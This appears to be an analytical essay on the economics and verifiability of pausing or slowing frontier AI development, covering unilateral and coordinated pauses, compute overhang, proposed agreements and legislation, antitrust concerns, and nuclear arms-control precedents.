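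Dearnaley, who thinks Anthropic's position is rational, gives some example numbers. Suppose a company believes there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds very capable AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. This leaves out the chance that others stop too. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and the others join with probability q. Stopping for good beats continuing if

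0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which requires q to be more than 57%. Few people would put the chance that high.

A company could also resume if nobody follows. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends this kind of pause, in which the company sets its own terms and moves its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If such an attempt fails and the lost time lowers the company's chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%, 0.78 replaces 0.6 in the inequality, and pausing is the better choice whenever q is more than 12%.

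Irving also doubts that getting a company to promise "we will stop if you do" is easier than getting it to stop. To keep the promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. But Irving's own plan has a similar weakness, because the company must judge whether its rivals have followed before deciding whether to resume. Its managers would be under commercial pressure to conclude that the rivals haven't.

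The 60% and 80% figures are also the company's own estimates, and each company probably thinks it is the safest. If they all think so, they all continue, and most of them must be wrong. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

### Overhang

An overhang is unused compute or ideas that build up during a pause and allow faster progress after it. Suppose a company stops training larger models for six months but keeps buying chips and looking for better methods. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency sixfold each year, after six months the company has twice the compute and methods about 2.4 times as good. Its next model can use nearly five times the effective compute of the last one, the same amount as if it had never paused. Users and safety testers would see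 one large jump instead of several small steps, and would have less time to find problems at each level.

Larsen and colleagues object to a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that companies agree not to train beyond a certain level of skill at predicting text. They argue that researchers would still have every incentive to find better algorithms, and that the unused ones could leak or be stolen and so speed up other developers. A company that broke the agreement could get back close to the old trend very quickly. Almost every way of slowing down has this problem to some degree. A limit on research compute leaves chips that a company can switch back, and a waiting period leaves a finished model on a server.

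Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because an overhang makes things worse only if the faster progress later does more harm than the time gained first does good. Suppose a six-month pause is followed by three months in which developers make nine months of progress. Progress is then back on the old schedule, but the pause has given extra time to prepare at every point before that, and only the gradual approach has been lost. If the limits are lifted slowly, or never, there may be no jump. The better remedy is to slow the research as well, so that less unused progress builds up. This would also lengthen the delay, for the same reason that Anthropic's six weeks counted for so little.

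A pause could also reduce progress after it ends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous writer argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and slow progress. The writer considers this a disaster, but someone who wants more time might welcome it. If Anthropic stopped alone, investors would probably move their money to OpenAI or Google, and the field as a whole would see neither a winter nor much of an overhang.

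### When a whole country stops

Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz thinks the danger from China is manageable because the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain Chinese developers, such as its chip controls. The US lead of 6 to 12 months in Amodei's essay supports a slowdown of a few months, but not the many years that Lifland wants.

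Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an agreement. If China's government seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down. This is Irving's conditional pause on a national scale. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accordingly suggests that domestic regulation might come before an international deal, although the group's earlier plan had the deal come first.

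A national halt would also free a very large number of chips. If American companies stopped training, Nvidia would look for other buyers, and any chips that reached China despite the export controls could help developers there catch up sooner. The halt would therefore slow the frontier more if the controls stayed in force, even though the controls are a product of the rivalry that the halt is supposed to ease.

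The United States has given up a whole class of weapons on its own before. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited further work to defence. His decision made it easier to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, an international ban that many countries joined, including the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian, where scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat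 official who defected that year, later wrote that people in the programme had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the American work was continuing in secret.

In the formula, s was at least 1. Soviet scientists lost little when the American weapons programme ended, because they drew mainly on civilian biology, which researchers around the world went on publishing. The new genetic techniques also gave them a reason to do more.

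Still, few historians regard Nixon's decision as a mistake. His advisers thought that biological weapons were unreliable and that poorer countries might copy them if the United States made them look useful. They also believed that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack, so American security did not depend on Soviet restraint. It is much less clear that the United States would have a comparable safeguard if it stopped developing AI and a rival built systems far more capable than its own.

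## What a coordinated slowdown could change

A company that pauses alone delays progress only until its nearest competitor catches up, which takes a few months at most. If the leading American and Chinese companies slowed down together, the nearest competitor would be much further behind. If that competitor trailed by 18 months and worked at 30% of its usual speed, because it had few chips and no new leading models to study, it would need 60 months to catch up. The 18 months and the 30% are both guesses. The estimate also assumes that the companies in the agreement stop completely, and most proposals ask for less than that.

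### Freezing compute

If an agreement let companies keep training new models but capped the compute for each one at current levels, better methods would still make each model stronger than the last. With compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, efficiency accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, and that part would continue.

The fourfold rate is an estimate from 2024. A newer guide is the record capacity of a single data centre, which at one doubling every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. With 3.3 in place of 4, the share of growth that remains is

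ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 3.3) = 1.79 / 2.99 = 60%

Under a freeze, an improvement that now takes a year would take 20 months. But data centre capacity only shows how large a training run could be. If training runs at companies like Anthropic have grown more slowly than their data centres, a freeze would slow progress even less.

A coordinated freeze on training compute would slow progress less if AI is speeding up the search for better methods. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. If better methods account for all of the extra speed, they now contribute about 80% of the improvement. Anthropic could then freeze its training compute and still progress 1.6 times as fast as it did in the earlier period, when its compute was growing.

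However, researchers need compute to find better methods. A freeze on all of a company's compute would limit their experiments, unlike a freeze on only the size of training runs. In the model that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If labour (people and AI agents together) doubles every year and research compute grows 3.3-fold, the natural logarithm of research speed rises by 0.55 × 0.69 + 0.45 × 1.19, or about 0.92 a year. If research compute is frozen, it rises by only 0.38 a year.

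Nothing would change on the first day of the freeze. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so they need ever more effort to keep improving methods at the same rate. If the rate of improvement eventually settles in proportion to the growth in effort, it would fall to about 42% of its old value. Efficiency would then improve roughly twofold a year instead of sixfold. Effective compute would grow at about 25% of its original rate, so an improvement that now takes a year would take about four.

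The true figure could be lower still. AI agents run on chips too, so a company with a fixed number of chips could add agents only by making each one use less computing power or by taking chips from experiments and customers. Researchers would also miss methods that work well only at large scale. The 25% depends on an invented rate for labour. Still, the range from 25% to 60% suggests that it matters a great deal whether an agreement covers research as well as training.

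### What inspectors could check

Larsen and Dean point out that a proposal slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as training compute or labour, or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. Some of these inputs are much easier to check than others.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor, because so few companies make them. Most of the advanced ones come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory. They would have more trouble finding the millions that companies have already bought, some of which smugglers have moved across borders.

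Large data centres are also hard to hide. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, a company would need about 39,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at a third of their top speed. With cooling, they would draw roughly 50 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. A run of 10^24 operations in the same time would need only about 390 chips and half a megawatt, so it could be done in an ordinary commercial building.

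Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs caused some alarm. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI and a common one in similar rules. A treaty that banned only runs above that threshold would have allowed Anthropic to train those models.

A lower threshold would help for a while, but as methods improve, a project needs fewer chips to get the same results. The table shows how long a hidden project would take to match today's best models, assuming it can use every improvement in methods.

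| Yearly gain in efficiency | Hidden project with 10% of the compute | Hidden project with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | 17.6 years |

Slower research therefore makes an agreement last longer as well as slowing its members. According to the LessWrong user backslashN, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead make advances in methods public and monitor every group of chips large enough to use them. This requires the members to move ahead before unmonitored chips become dangerous, and backslashN fears that they soon will be or already are. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that a model as good as Claude Fable 5 would still need about 10^26 operations, even with the better methods of 2026.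 Anyone doing this in secret would have to hide a lot of chips, but by the sixfold row, a tenth as many will be enough in 16 months.

Research is the hardest to check, because a chip running an experiment looks much like a chip answering customers' questions. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job, including its owner, the type of chip, the time, the model and the data. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Each company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the logs, the sorting and the published reports. The auditor could also use the logs to see which model did the work, and so enforce a waiting period before companies use a new model for research.

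Larsen and Dean say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could rent chips elsewhere, or label capabilities research as something else. Some customers also pay for a service that keeps no record of what they asked, so the auditor has less to read. Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

An error of that size would be tolerable. Suppose it equals six percentage points of a company's total compute. In their example, the company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, and the cap is 15%. If labour stays the same, Tadepalli's formula implies that the cap would slow research to 52% of its previous speed. A company that secretly used 21% would work at 61%. It would gain a real advantage but still be far slower than before the agreement.

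Inspectors verifying a slowdown would see trade secrets. When Anthropic removed information from METR's assessment, METR kept the right to say so, and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing. This arrangement could work between states if both trusted the inspectors, though a government might not accept an inspector's findings about its main rival without seeing the evidence. Anthropic has also proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents and how they divide their compute. Those numbers would be useful, but another country could rely on them only if outsiders could verify them.

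### Proposals from researchers, Congress and the companies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most restrictive draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. The draft describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. People could keep using existing models.

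At a third of their top speed, 16 H100s would take almost six years to perform 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored group could not reach the banned size in any useful time. MIRI's draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Based on the table above, that ban is essential, because after 2.6 years of sixfold annual gains, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 today. Governments would also find it the hardest part to enforce, since it restricts what scientists may work on, not just what they may buy.

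The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would not bind China. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The objection in the title points to a real difficulty, because a list of warning signs has to be broad enough to catch a dangerous system early. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. If the United States passed either measure alone, the effects would be those of a national halt.

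The companies want something milder. Amodei set out three steps in September. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In November he said he wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping the export controls.

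He also proposed that Congress require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait. Lifland, who would make the wait longer, estimates that if the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

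Jakub Pachocki proposed limits on how well models can predict text. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that such a measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Both also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier companies. Another signatory, John Schulman, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

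### The antitrust problem

Other developers had backed Amodei's call by mid-September, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed Sam Altman among those who agreed that development needed to slow down. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, September 2026).

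American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept this as a justification for limiting competition.

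Similar public statements are not an agreement, so the suit may well fail. It could still discourage the private meetings that a real agreement would need. Perhaps for this reason, Pachocki proposed that each company adopt the common limits individually. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

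A law would avoid the problem, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring. The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary promise instead. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. The accord could make a later agreement easier to check, but it encouraged the companies to press ahead. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only a start.

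### What limits on nuclear weapons achieved

Governments have agreed to limit a weapons technology several times, and the number of nuclear tests each year is public. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva that summer and designed a network of about 170 monitoring stations on land, but the governments never agreed on how to run it.

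The pause lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not do so then. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his scientists that the Soviet Union would resume testing. Andrei Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him. The Soviet tests began on 1 September, during the crisis over Berlin, and by the end of October they had included a bomb of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric testing the following April.

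| Year | Nuclear tests worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 |
| 1958 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 |
| 1961 | 71 |
| 1962 | 178 |

Governments hurried to test nuclear weapons before the 1958–61 moratorium and again after it. From 1959 to 1962 there were 252 tests, or 63 a year, slightly more than in 1957. The pause seems to have changed when tests happened more than it prevented them, though the count shows little about what scientists learned from each test. Laboratories kept working on new designs throughout the pause, which is the clearest historical case of an overhang.

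The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The two governments wanted to ban underground tests too, but small ones looked like earthquakes on the instruments of the time. To settle doubtful cases, the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union offered three. So testing moved underground, where the United States carried out 815 of its 1,030 tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons such as MIRVs. It made very large bombs harder to test, so it affected which weapons were developed more than how fast.

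Limits on AI training could be less effective if inspectors can see large pretraining runs but not reinforcement learning or small experiments, because companies will put more effort into what the inspectors can't see.

The American halt has lasted much longer. The last Soviet test was in October 1990, and Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. President Clinton extended the moratorium and in 1996 signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. The weapons laboratories turned to computer simulation and have refurbished old warheads, and no entirely new design has entered the American arsenal since.

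The limit on nuclear testing slowed the technology and outlasted the good relations that had made it possible. But by 1992 the military wanted few new warheads, and the existing ones worked. Countries kept the halt partly because they had little to gain by breaking it. AI companies, by contrast, would have customers waiting for every improvement.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 amendment cut the limit to one site each. Both sides relied on satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's. The United States closed its only site in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet leaders denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and took the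 radar down.

The treaty survived this cheating because one radar did not change the strategic balance, and because the United States found it long before it was finished. For thirty years neither country built a nationwide defence, although both kept studying the technology, and the United States spent tens of billions of dollars on research in the 1980s and 1990s. The United States withdrew in 2002, after six months' notice, because President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

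### Cheating and chokepoints

Those who expect coordination on AI to fail can argue that cheating would bring a bigger advantage in AI than in nuclear testing. One more nuclear test never decided anything, but some people believe that a few months' lead in AI could become permanent. Suppose the United States and China freeze their progress with the United States seven months ahead, and one of them secretly resumes for six months before the other finds out. The American lead would shrink to one month if China cheated and grow to 13 months if the United States did. China would therefore have at least as much reason as the United States to insist on inspections, and American companies would have to let in inspectors whom China trusted.

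A cheat's gain depends on how quickly the others notice and restart. That gives members a reason to keep their chips and teams ready, as the Soviet Union stayed ready to test nuclear weapons before September 1961. The same readiness makes a sudden collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because everyone would restart at once with years of unused ideas. An agreement that moved chips to serving customers and safety research, as Larsen and Dean suggest, would have this problem too, but companies would have an income while they waited. In their example, customers' share of compute rises from 19% to 51%.

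On the other hand, the number of parties is small. Perhaps a dozen companies can train a frontier model, and a few governments control the supply of chips. Nuclear negotiators had no such advantage, since any country with uranium and enough money could try to build a bomb. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a state that cheated would need new ones every few years. The United States could offer to relax its export controls in return for inspections, which would give China something it wants.

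This advantage shrinks as China builds its own chip industry and as better methods reduce the number of chips a project needs. A freeze on very large training runs could probably be verified now, and limits on research compute might be verifiable if companies start keeping the records. Limits on ideas would be much harder to verify. On these numbers, an agreement could hold for several years but would need renegotiating well before that period ends. That is much more time than any company can gain alone, though far short of the permanent ban some people hope for.

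### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither government has publicly proposed any of this to the other. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers.

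Trump and Xi do not seem equally worried about AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. Xi gives up little by saying this, since a slowdown at the frontier would hold back American companies first.

A channel for reporting accidents does not limit AI development. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban, but by then they had been negotiating the ban for almost five years. The United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on AI. When Amodei praised the government's recent steps with China at the end of November, the only specific step he named was the incident channel.
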